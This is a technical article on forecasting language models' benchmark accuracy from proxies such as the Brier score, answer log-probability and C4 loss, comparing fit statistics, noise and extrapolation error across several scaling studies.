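Meta used older Llama 2 models in its fit, so it had to assume that both generations followed the same curve from log-likelihood to accuracy, even though Llama 2 had different training data and a different tokenizer. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that a developer planning a frontier training run has no older models that already perform at the planned model's level.

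### RMSE and R²

Researchers usually describe how well a curve fits with two numbers. For n models:

RMSE = √((1/n) × Σ (accuracy − fitted accuracy)²)

R² = 1 − Σ (accuracy − fitted accuracy)² / Σ (accuracy − mean accuracy)²

RMSE (root mean square error) is the typical size of a miss, so an RMSE of 0.015 means about 1.5 percentage points. R² compares the misses with the spread of the accuracies themselves. It is 1 for a perfect fit, and 0 for a curve that does no better than guessing the average accuracy every time. If SD is the standard deviation of the accuracies, the two are related by

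R² = 1 − RMSE²/SD²

The same typical miss can therefore give very different values of R²:

| Accuracies spread evenly over | SD | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 80% | 0.16 | 0.015 | 0.99 |
| 48% to 55% | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.44 |

A scaling study usually looks like the first row. Its models span several orders of magnitude of compute, so their accuracies run from near chance to fairly high. Both the proxy and the accuracy improve with scale, and almost any quantity that changes steadily with scale, often including training compute itself, will give a high R². In the first row, even an RMSE of 3.6 points would leave R² at 0.95. A developer's choice between two training recipes is closer to the second row, where errors of that size would make the curve useless.

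A high R² also doesn't show that the curve has the right shape. The two-parameter logistic in the three-model example has an R² of 0.90, even though its floor is wrong. The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* fits a straight line to data from a clearly curved relation and gets an R² of about 0.85. Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, simulated data from known curves and fitted competing formulas to the data. Even when another statistical measure favored the true formula by a factor of up to 500, R² differed between the formulas only in the third to fifth decimal place.

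These problems matter less when researchers compare several proxies on the same models and the same benchmark. The standard deviation of the accuracies is then the same for every proxy, so R² and RMSE rank the proxies the same way. Across benchmarks or studies, RMSE is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on how widely the accuracies are spread.

### Noise from the choice of questions

Even the right curve would miss some of the measured accuracies, because they are noisy. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so at an accuracy of 50% the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/1172), or about 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends 2.9 percentage points either way.

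A curve can have an RMSE well below the 1.5-point standard error on this benchmark. The standard error describes how much a score would change with a fresh set of questions, but all the models in a scaling study answer the same ones. If those questions happen to be easy, every model scores higher, so the whole curve moves up and the points stay close to it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the standard error of the difference between two models, A and B, that answer the same questions:

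SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If each model's score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points when r is 0 and 1.5 points when r is 0.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the difference is about as noisy as a single score. This corresponds to an r of about 0.5.

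Checkpoints from the same training run have even more in common. Bhagia and colleagues found that a small model's ARC-Challenge accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points over its last ten checkpoints, while the standard error of that accuracy was about 1.4 percentage points. They fitted their logistic curves to about 1,400 data points from 16 training runs. Neighbouring data points from one run largely repeat each other, so the fit is weaker evidence than 1,400 separate models would provide.

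Whether the shared noise matters depends on what is being forecast. A developer predicting the next model's ARC-Challenge score can mostly ignore it, since that model will face the same questions. But someone predicting how well the model will answer science questions in general has to account for all of it, even if the curve fits closely.

Proxies that use probabilities can be less noisy than accuracy on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's probability for the correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance per question is 1/4 if each question is scored 1 or 0 according to the model's preferred answer, but 1/12 if it is scored by the probability itself. On 1,172 questions, the standard error would fall from 1.5 percentage points to 0.8.

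### Rank correlation

Sometimes only the order of the models matters. Spearman's ρ measures how well one quantity orders n models as another does. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d²/(n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a proxy puts five models in the same order as accuracy, except that it swaps two neighbours. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ is 0.9. Kendall's τ, which van Adrichem and colleagues use, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In this example, nine of the ten pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ is 0.8.

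Rank correlation is the better measure for a developer who wants to pick the best of several data sets or training recipes. It requires no fitted curve, so a badly chosen floor can't affect it, but it doesn't predict the score itself.

A wide range of scale inflates rank correlation much as it inflates R². If each model has ten times the compute of the one before, nearly every proxy will order them correctly. A fair test of whether a proxy can help choose between recipes uses models with similar compute, but these often have similar accuracies, so noise can reverse their order. Swapping two models adjacent in rank lowers ρ by the same amount whether their accuracies are nearly equal or far apart.

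Van Adrichem and colleagues faced this when they compared ways of ranking models on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. To establish the true order, they collected more than 4,000 answers per problem from each of the 14 models that scored below 1%. They then kept only a set of models in which they could tell every pair apart with 95% confidence.

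## Which proxy fits accuracy best when all are tested on the same models?

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple measured all three proxies on one family of models and found that each fitted accuracy almost perfectly. They concluded that developers can use whichever proxy is easiest to calculate. Their data support this for models that differ mainly in scale, but the evidence is much weaker for models of similar scale.

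### The models and the fits

The study comprises 130 training runs, with models ranging from about 40 million to 17.6 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on 357 billion tokens, using 3.8×10^22 FLOPs. Apart from some extra runs on C4 web text, every model was trained on the same mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The architecture and tokenizer also stayed the same. Training tokens per parameter ranged from 10 to 160.

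For each benchmark, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the two-parameter logistic curve mapping each proxy to accuracy. The table gives R², with RMSE in percentage points in brackets.

| Benchmark | Brier score | Answer log-probability | Answer log-probability, corrected for length | C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.9965 (0.8) | 0.9946 (1.0) | 0.9888 (1.3) | 0.9926 (1.1) |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.9941 (0.7) | 0.9865 (1.1) | 0.9803 (1.2) | 0.9905 (0.9) |
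| SciQ | 0.9942 (1.0) | 0.9840 (1.6) | 0.9776 (1.8) | 0.9853 (1.5) |
| PIQA | 0.9945 (0.5) | 0.9931 (0.6) | 0.9864 (0.8) | 0.9945 (0.5) |
| HellaSwag | 0.9991 (0.3) | 0.9997 (0.2) | 0.9997 (0.2) | 0.9997 (0.2) |
| MMLU | not given | not given | not given | 0.9744 (1.6) |

The Brier score fits accuracy best on the three science tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ) and ties with C4 loss on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. It comes last of the four proxies on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a short scene. All of these gaps are small. On ARC-Challenge, the Brier score's lead over C4 loss is 0.2 percentage points, or two to three questions. Its lead looks bigger when measured by the share of variation in accuracy each proxy leaves unexplained, which on SciQ is 1.5% for C4 loss and 0.6% for the Brier score.

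Correcting the answer log-probability for length made the fit worse on four of the five benchmarks. This is surprising because the study also corrects for length when it computes accuracy on these benchmarks. The result matters in practice because Meta used a length-corrected log-probability for its Llama 3 forecast.

The comparison covers less than the general conclusion suggests. It omits seven of the study's twelve main benchmarks, including the trivia, mathematics and programming tests. For MMLU, it covers only losses on text. It has no error bars, and the results on the five benchmarks are not independent because they all come from the same family of models.

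Krajewski and colleagues don't state how many models they used in each fit. Their main analysis uses runs with about 20 tokens per parameter, and they list roughly 48 such runs with at least 3×10^18 FLOPs. If they fitted the proxies only to these runs, model size, data and compute all grew together, which left little room for the proxies to differ.

These figures come from the December 2025 version of the study, which Krajewski and colleagues later published at ICLR 2026. The ICLR abstract keeps the claim that a simple curve predicts accuracy from training compute, but drops the December abstract's claim that this works better than two-stage prediction.

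### Why the Brier score has a head start

The Brier score uses the same questions and answer options as accuracy. Misleading wording in a few questions can therefore worsen a model's Brier score and lower its accuracy without affecting its loss on C4. A model's performance on particular questions also fluctuates during training, and the Brier score reflects some of that fluctuation. This helps it match the measured accuracies but doesn't help much with forecasting, because nobody can predict such fluctuations from scale.

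The answer log-probability also uses the benchmark's own questions, but it fitted accuracy worse than C4 loss on ARC-Challenge, SciQ and PIQA, so using those questions isn't enough to make a proxy fit better. The Brier score has the further advantage of taking the wrong answers into account.

The choice of curve may also have helped the Brier score. The two-parameter logistic has no floor at chance level, so it fits a long flat stretch of weak models poorly. These models can have very different losses, but those that spread their probability evenly over the options would have similar Brier scores and cluster at one end of the curve.

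No proxy had much room to beat the others by a wide margin. Krajewski and colleagues also used a version of accuracy as a predictor, apparently the score without the length correction. On the four benchmarks where they report this predictor, it missed the final accuracy by 0.7 to 1.1 points, and its R² was slightly below the Brier score's on all four. If a slightly different way of scoring the same answers misses by this much, a proxy that misses by one point is about as accurate as anyone could expect.

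### Scale as a common cause

Within one training recipe, a proxy and accuracy can be closely correlated even if they are otherwise only weakly related, because both tend to improve with training compute. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among children because both increase with age.

Training compute is a useful baseline for the proxies because it contains no information about what any model learned. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a two-parameter curve directly from compute to accuracy and got an average R² of 0.986, with a typical error of 1.1 points. This is in the same range as the results for C4 loss, although the comparison isn't exact because the average covers more benchmarks and leaves out the largest runs and those close to chance.

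The choice of text hardly mattered either. The study includes losses on five texts, and on ARC-Easy their R² values all fall between 0.9919 and 0.9926. On MMLU, the loss on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, predicted accuracy best, with an R² of 0.978. The worst of the five, with 0.969, was the loss on what appears to be the text of the MMLU questions, shown after five worked examples, although it should have had an advantage on this benchmark.

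Krajewski and colleagues also tried to predict a model's overall MMLU score from its accuracy on single MMLU subjects. Sociology was the best predictor, with an R² of 0.988, while global facts had an R² of only 0.24. Fewer than a fifth of the subjects predicted the overall score better than loss on OpenWebText2 did, even though every subject counts towards that score and OpenWebText2 does not. Accuracy on one subject is noisy because it comes from a small share of the questions, whereas loss is averaged over a great many tokens and follows scale closely. Loss can therefore be the better predictor when the models differ mainly in scale.

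### What a comparison at equal compute would add

Five runs in the Apple study could provide a fairer test, because they all used about 10^20 FLOPs but should still differ in accuracy. They divided that compute differently between parameters and data. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from the numbers of parameters and tokens, and the last column shows the HellaSwag accuracy it predicts for each run.

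| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 billion | 12.9 billion | 10 | 49% |
| 0.96 billion | 18.3 billion | 19 | 49% |
| 0.69 billion | 25.8 billion | 37 | 47% |
| 0.48 billion | 36.5 billion | 76 | 44% |
| 0.32 billion | 51.6 billion | 161 | 40% |

Training compute cannot predict the differences in accuracy here, because it is nearly the same in every row while accuracy varies by about nine points. A good proxy would rank the five models correctly and roughly match the gaps between them. Krajewski and colleagues have released their models' losses and benchmark results, so other researchers can run at least part of this test. They could also test the whole series by removing the trend with compute from both the proxy and accuracy, then checking whether models with unusually good proxy values for their compute also have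 unusually high accuracy.

Small differences between proxies would matter much more if the models had similar accuracies. The reported figures imply that the ARC-Easy accuracies had a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the standard deviation were only 2 points and each proxy's prediction errors stayed the same size, R² would fall from 0.997 to 0.84 for the Brier score, from 0.995 to 0.75 for the answer log-probability, and from 0.993 to 0.70 for C4 loss. The errors might not stay the same size, however. Patel and colleagues argue that loss is poorly aligned with benchmark performance when developers compare architectures, data sets or recipes, so C4 loss could do worse than this.

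### The model-ladder study

Bhagia and colleagues tested proxies by using them to forecast the accuracy of larger models. Their small models, which they call a ladder, had 190 million, 370 million, 760 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The sixteen runs took 5.2×10^21 FLOPs in total.

The targets were two OLMo 2 models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Both had the same architecture and data mixture as the ladder models. The smaller target was trained on more than 500 tokens per parameter, so the forecasts had to extend well beyond the ladder in training length as well as in size.

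Bhagia and colleagues compared three proxies:

- the negative log-probability of the correct answer, divided by its length in bytes, which they call task loss
- the evaluation loss on C4
- task cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the correct answer's option probability, averaged over the questions

They did not test the Brier score. Of the three proxies, task cross-entropy is the most similar to it, because it also takes the wrong answers into account.

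They made two-stage predictions with each proxy, fitting the basic scaling law to the average of each run's last five checkpoints to reduce noise. They used logistic curves to map task loss and C4 loss to accuracy. Task cross-entropy had a nearly linear relation to accuracy, so they used a curve that is almost straight for weak models and levels off at 100% for strong ones.

The table shows how far the chained forecasts were from the measured accuracies, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for the 7-billion-parameter target and the second for the 13-billion-parameter one.

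| Benchmark | Questions | Answer log-probability (task loss) | C4 loss | Task cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6, 0.3 | 1.1, 2.6 | 9.0, 10.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2, 2.1 | 3.7, 4.7 | 5.9, 8.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0, 9.9 | 1.0, 1.7 | 4.5, 5.4 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2, 1.6 | 3.7, 4.7 | 0.5, 0.8 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6, 1.2 | 2.5, 2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1, 3.5 | 4.2, 5.2 | 1.9, 2.0 |
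| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4, 11.1 | 0.9, 2.5 | 13.1, 12.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2, 3.8 | 1.0, 5.1 | 3.5, 0.1 |
| Average | | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.0, 3.5 | 5.1, 5.3 |

No proxy was best on every benchmark. Each was best for both targets on two: task loss on MMLU and HellaSwag, C4 loss on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and task cross-entropy on Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, which test social and everyday reasoning. On PIQA and OpenBookQA, the best proxy depended on the target. The choice of proxy made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, where switching from task loss to C4 loss cut the error for the smaller target from 10.4 points to 0.9.

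C4 loss has the lowest average error, but only because of the two ARC benchmarks. Without them, task loss has an average error of about 2.0 points for both targets, compared with 2.4 and 3.9 for C4 loss. Task loss also has a lower error than C4 loss when each benchmark is weighted by its number of questions, at 1.9 and 2.2 points compared with 2.1 and 3.3.

Bhagia and colleagues recommend task loss for general use. They give most weight to MMLU and HellaSwag because results on large benchmarks are less noisy. They also suspect that C4 happens to contain text similar to some of the benchmarks, so its success might not carry over to other subjects. Task loss seems a reasonable default, but the recommendation rests on two benchmarks and two targets from the same family.

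### Where the forecast errors came from

On the ARC benchmarks, task loss failed mainly because the scaling law predicted it badly. The law overestimated task loss for the two targets by 7% and 9% on ARC-Challenge and by 13% and 16% on ARC-Easy, which made the accuracy forecasts too low. It underestimated C4 loss by only 2.0% and 3.8%.

Errors in the two steps can also cancel, so a small final error is weak evidence that both steps work. On Social IQa, the forecast of the smaller target's task loss was off by 4.3%. The curve from task loss to accuracy was off by 4.7% even when Bhagia and colleagues gave it the target's true task loss, but the forecast that combined both steps was off by only 2.0%.

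Luck can affect these rankings a lot. On OpenBookQA, both targets scored about 49%, although the larger one used more than twice the compute, so any proxy that predicted a clear improvement had to be wrong about at least one of them. C4 loss was the best proxy for the smaller target and the worst for the larger one.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest identifying unreliable benchmarks in advance by measuring how much task loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of the largest small model. Across ten benchmarks, including two they had left out of the main comparison as too noisy, these fluctuations correlated at 0.82 with the error of the curve mapping task loss to accuracy. The correlation depends heavily on WinoGrande, one of the two noisy benchmarks, which has both the largest fluctuations and the largest error. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.33, so the check can flag an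 extremely unreliable benchmark but doesn't distinguish the others very well.

The same ladder also gave usable forecasts for a third target, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens with more than 200 times the ladder's total compute. Using task loss, Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy to within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Errors were larger overall than for the two smaller targets, and those on the ARC benchmarks were again among the worst.

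### Why task cross-entropy fitted well and forecast badly

Task cross-entropy predicted accuracy better than task loss did when each target's true proxy value was known, with an average error of 2.75% compared with 3.6%. This agrees with the Apple study, where the Brier score, which also includes the wrong answers, usually had the closest fit. But when the scaling law had to predict the proxy value first, task cross-entropy had the largest average error of the three proxies.

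Task cross-entropy varies so little between models that a small error in predicting it becomes a large error in accuracy. On PIQA, which has two options per question, random guessing gives a task cross-entropy of 0.69. A model with 83% accuracy has one of 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of only about 52% for the correct answer. Dividing the log-probabilities by answer length pulls the options' probabilities close together, so a model can rank the correct answer first while giving it only slightly more probability. For the larger target on PIQA, the scaling law's prediction of task cross-entropy was off by 0.6% and the final accuracy forecast by 2.9%. On ARC-Challenge, an error of 4.7% grew to 19.5%.

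When fitted to task cross-entropy, the scaling law also tended to underestimate the performance of the smallest and largest ladder models after short training and overestimate it after long training. Bhagia and colleagues doubt that the law would hold for this proxy at much larger scales.

A Brier score calculated from the same length-corrected probabilities would have a similar problem. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 52% on every two-option question would have a Brier score of about 0.46, compared with 0.50 for one that gave both options the same probability. The score would change by only about 0.04 as accuracy rose from chance level to 83%.

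## Is the proxy that scales most smoothly also the closest to accuracy?

The proxy that scales most smoothly is usually not the closest to accuracy. The log-probability of the correct answer tends to improve steadily with scale, partly because it leaves out the wrong answers. Accuracy depends on the wrong answers too, so a proxy that includes them is closer to accuracy but harder to predict from scale. Much of the evidence comes from a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly.

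### The dispute about sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replies that most of the reported jumps in performance come from how researchers score the answers.

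In a simple model, an answer is five tokens long and earns a point only if all five are correct. If the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of earning the point rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then looked for this pattern in real models:

- They gave two kinds of arithmetic problem to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The share of exactly correct answers jumped with scale, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test problems, they could also see that even the smallest model scored above chance.
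- They looked at published jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the jumps appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.
- They took BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in multiple-choice accuracy and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared.
- They produced new jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitably harsh score.

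The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two scores. The LaMDA test is the most relevant because it suggests that forecasters could get a smooth trend from the Brier score when they can't get one from accuracy.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, plus 28 smaller ones, and tested them on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. They plotted each score against the model's loss on its training text, which should be close to an evaluation loss because they repeated few documents. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

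Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark, C-Eval, with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the models reached it, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't show the models were getting better at the task. On a test where A, B, C and D are correct equally often, a model that always answers A with complete certainty scores 1.5, while a model that always gives each letter 25% scores 0.75. The second model's lower score is better because it is less overconfident, but it knows no more about the questions.

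They make the same objection to the LaMDA result. They suspect that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo divided the Brier score by the number of options, which would put chance level between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown. In that case, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the smaller models' smooth improvement wasn't progress on the task.

The two papers are compatible on most points. Exact-match scoring can make steady progress look like a jump, and models can also go through a long stretch without learning anything useful for a hard benchmark. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps and leave others. Du and colleagues' rescoring covers only two benchmarks, both exams. Small models' trouble with lettered options might explain part of the threshold, but the models improved from the start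 on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

The Brier score has two weaknesses for forecasting. It can improve smoothly while accuracy stays at chance, and it can plateau once it reaches 0.75, at which point, like flat accuracy, it gives forecasters no trend to extrapolate.

A different problem with the answer log-probability is that it can improve without accuracy improving. Du and colleagues discuss earlier work by Xia and others, who found that the perplexity of the correct answer fell smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But the perplexity of the wrong answers fell too, and the two separated only near the end of training. Until then, the models were not getting better at choosing between the answers.

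### How closely each question follows compute

The fullest evidence comes from a later study by Schaeffer and colleagues (ICML 2025) on why downstream capabilities are hard to predict. They tested five families of public models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Some series contained models of different sizes, such as nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Others contained checkpoints from a single training run, such as seven OLMo-7B checkpoints saved after 4 billion to 2.4 trillion tokens.

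For each question, the study calculated the correlation between training compute and the score across the models in a series, then counted how many of these correlations were high. The table shows the results for ARC-Challenge.

| Score for each question | Share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Answer log-probability | about 90% |
| Option probability of the correct answer | about 40% |
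| Brier score | about 40% |
| Accuracy (right or wrong) | lower still |

Most of the drop comes from rescaling the probabilities to the listed options, and converting them to a Brier score then changes little. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a continuous score isn't enough to restore predictability, which makes the Brier score less promising than the 2023 paper suggested.

They found the same order on most other benchmarks. To check this, they summarised the correlations for each benchmark and model series in four ways, including the mean and the median. The order held in at least 82.4% of cases when they used Pearson's correlation, 85.6% with Spearman's and 90.4% with Kendall's. All four summaries describe the same set of correlations, so these cases are weaker evidence than the same number of separate tests would be.

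Some model series also cover a narrow range of training compute, which leaves little room for scores to change with it. The INCITE checkpoints differ only about fourfold in compute, compared with 600-fold for OLMo-7B. Schaeffer and colleagues describe INCITE as a slight outlier but suspect a different cause, that its training data contained benchmark questions.

Part of the further drop for accuracy occurs because a single question is scored either right or wrong, so its score can't rise steadily with compute. Suppose seven models of increasing size answer a question, and only the largest gets it right. The rank correlation is just 0.61, even though no model did worse than a smaller one. If the largest three get it right, the correlation is 0.87. Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, because option probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1.

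### How wrong answers disturb the trend

Forecasting an option probability, a Brier score or accuracy also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers change. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rise together as compute increases, plausibly because a better model is more likely to favour materials, such as iron or magma, when the question calls for one. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

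The table shows how this could affect the question about Earth's core, with invented numbers for four models.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Iron | Magma | Basalt and quartz, each | Answer log-probability | Option probability of iron | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.004 | −4.6 | 0.38 | 0.52 | right |
| 10^20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.005 | −3.9 | 0.25 | 0.96 | wrong |
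| 10^21 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.005 | −3.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | right |
| 10^22 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.015 | −2.5 | 0.47 | 0.42 | right |

The raw probability of iron, the correct answer, doubles at every step, so its log-probability rises in a straight line and has a rank correlation of 1 with compute. The probability of magma rises sharply in the second model and then falls back. This rise and fall reduces the correlation to 0.6 for the option probability and the Brier score (counting lower scores as better), and to 0.26 for accuracy.

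A forecaster with data from only the first three models could predict the fourth's answer log-probability almost exactly but would have little idea of its Brier score.

### Do these fluctuations average out?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fluctuations on single questions matter even to forecasters, who usually care about a whole benchmark. Accuracy and the Brier score aren't linear in the probabilities, so they conclude that the fluctuations don't cancel out across questions. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was nearly as probable as the correct answer. They support their conclusion with reasoning and an example, but don't measure how much fluctuation remains in the averages.

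The argument is right that a forecaster can't calculate accuracy from the average probability of the correct answer and the average probability of the wrong ones. If two benchmarks have the same averages, models will score lower on the one where the probability on wrong answers is concentrated on one tempting answer per question than on the one where it is spread out. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't remove this difference.

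But random fluctuations in the scores shrink with averaging, whether or not the scores are linear. Suppose 30% of ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions flipped between right and wrong at random from one model to the next. If the flips were independent, the benchmark's accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points, even though the results on hundreds of individual questions would look unpredictable.

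Averaging over questions doesn't smooth out fluctuations that many questions share. If a model starts assigning more probability to the letter A regardless of the question, for example, the probability of a wrong answer rises on about three quarters of the questions. A developer could measure how much of the fluctuation is shared by checking whether scores on two random halves of a benchmark depart from their trends in the same direction.

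### Why all the proxies can still fit accuracy well

In the Apple study, Krajewski and colleagues compared benchmark averages with accuracy and found that every proxy fitted it almost perfectly. This seems to conflict with the results above, but Schaeffer and colleagues compared single questions with compute.

Averaging alone could account for much of the gap. Suppose the scores on 1,000 questions follow the same trend with compute, but independent fluctuations reduce each score's correlation with that trend to 0.5. The average score's correlation with the trend would still be above 0.99. Krajewski and colleagues mention a real example from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which performance on some individual problems didn't improve steadily with scale, although the overall trend was smooth.

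How well the Brier score performs as a proxy also depends on the target a study chooses. If a plausible wrong answer becomes more likely, the Brier score and accuracy can both get worse, which counts against the Brier score in Schaeffer and colleagues' study but in its favour in the Apple study.

Benchmark accuracy is sometimes predictable, since the Apple study's direct curve from compute to accuracy also fitted well. Schaeffer and colleagues' findings matter most for small benchmarks, forecasts of particular questions, and models so weak that most of the differences between them are noise.

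### Does the choice of proxy affect the first step?

Krajewski and colleagues compared the proxies only on the second step of a two-stage prediction, from proxy to accuracy. They state that the choice of proxy makes no difference to the first step, from scale to proxy. They cite *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) as showing that all metrics scale similarly, but that study doesn't support such a broad claim.

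Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six data sets, including web text, mathematics and code. They found that they could predict one loss from another with the formula

loss₁ = K × (loss₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

E₀ and E₁ are the floors of the two losses, K is a scaling factor, and κ sets how fast one loss approaches its floor relative to the other. The losses can come from models trained on different data sets, or from one model tested on different texts.

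A developer who has a scaling law for one data set and wants one for another can translate the old law instead of fitting a new one. With only eight models trained on the new data set, translation gave an R² of 0.986 to 0.991, while fitting a new law to those eight models alone gave an R² of 0.45 to 0.975.

All the quantities in these formulas are log scores, either on text or on the correct answer to a benchmark question. The study didn't test the Brier score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried to predict accuracy in an appendix, but they found it harder to fit than loss and noted that it also depends on the wrong answers, so they used only losses in the main study.

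Even the losses scaled at different rates. For models trained on one collection of educational web pages, the exponent κ for loss on the correct answers was 1.08 on HellaSwag and 0.36 on ARC-Easy. When the gap between training loss and its floor halves, the corresponding gap for the correct answers shrinks by 53% on HellaSwag but only 22% on ARC-Easy. These exponents are uncertain because the floors are hard to estimate, but the difference is large.

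Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted curves relating compute to answer loss on eight small models and used them to predict the loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model. The average error was 1.7% on HellaSwag but 14.3% on ARC-Easy. ARC-Easy was also a problem in the model-ladder study.

The ladder study provides more direct evidence against the claim. Task cross-entropy, which includes the wrong answers, fitted accuracy well but gave the worst forecasts when its own value was predicted from the scaling law. These studies did not test how well compute predicts the Brier score. Researchers could test this on the Apple models by fitting a curve from compute to each proxy on the smaller models and comparing the errors on the larger ones.

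### The trade-off

The error of a two-stage forecast has two sources:

error in accuracy ≈ slope of the curve × error in the predicted proxy + error of the curve itself

Using the answer log-probability should reduce the error in predicting the proxy, while using the Brier score should reduce the error in the curve that maps the proxy to accuracy. Which error matters more depends on how much larger the target model is than the models already trained. If it is only slightly larger, its proxy value is easy to estimate, and the proxy's closeness to accuracy matters most. As the gap in size grows, errors in predicting the proxy become more important.

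*DataDecide* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different task, using small models to choose the training data for a larger one. With very small models, comparing the probability of the correct answer identified the better data at least as often as using any other measure. Measures that also penalise probability on wrong answers behaved more like accuracy. Once the small models used more than about a tenth of the larger model's compute, these measures and accuracy tended to work better than the probability of the correct answer.

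At small scales, the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the correct one, even though the total doesn't show which answer a model favors. In very small models, the ability to produce plausible answers seems to reveal more about the training data than the choice between them does. That ability probably also contributes to the smooth trend in the answer log-probability, which includes the total as its format term.

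Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the trade-off. A forecaster could extrapolate the raw probability of every right and wrong answer to every question, then calculate the larger model's Brier score and accuracy from these. For ARC-Challenge, this would take about 4,700 curves, each fitted to a handful of models. Small errors could change the outcome on close questions. In the example above, the largest model gives iron a probability of 0.08 and magma 0.06, so overestimating magma by 40% would make the forecast count a right answer as wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether such curves would extrapolate accurately.

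## Does a close fit give an accurate forecast for a larger model?

A close fit doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Researchers measure fit on the same models they used to draw the curve, and they compare proxies using each model's actual proxy value. A forecaster has to extend the curve to a larger model and also predict that model's proxy value.

Krajewski and colleagues report errors on both fitted and held-out runs for three of their formulas. The table gives the average size of these errors in percentage points. They held out every run above 6×10^21 FLOPs. For the first formula in the table, they also held out the runs with the most data per parameter, and for the second, they also held out the results for more than 32 attempts per problem.

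| What the formula predicts | Error on fitted runs | Error on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single benchmarks, from model size and data size | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Success rate on HumanEval, a programming test, from compute and number of attempts | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Average score over ten benchmarks, from compute | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The held-out errors are two to four times as large as the errors on the fitted runs. They are still small, but the largest held-out models were trained with less than seven times the compute of the largest fitted runs.

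### How errors compound

Suppose a logistic curve from loss to accuracy runs from 25% to 100% and has a steepness of 10 per unit of loss. At the midpoint, accuracy changes by 0.75 × 10/4 = 1.875 per unit of loss. If the loss forecast there is wrong by 0.02, which is less than 1% of a typical loss, the accuracy forecast is wrong by about 3.75 percentage points.

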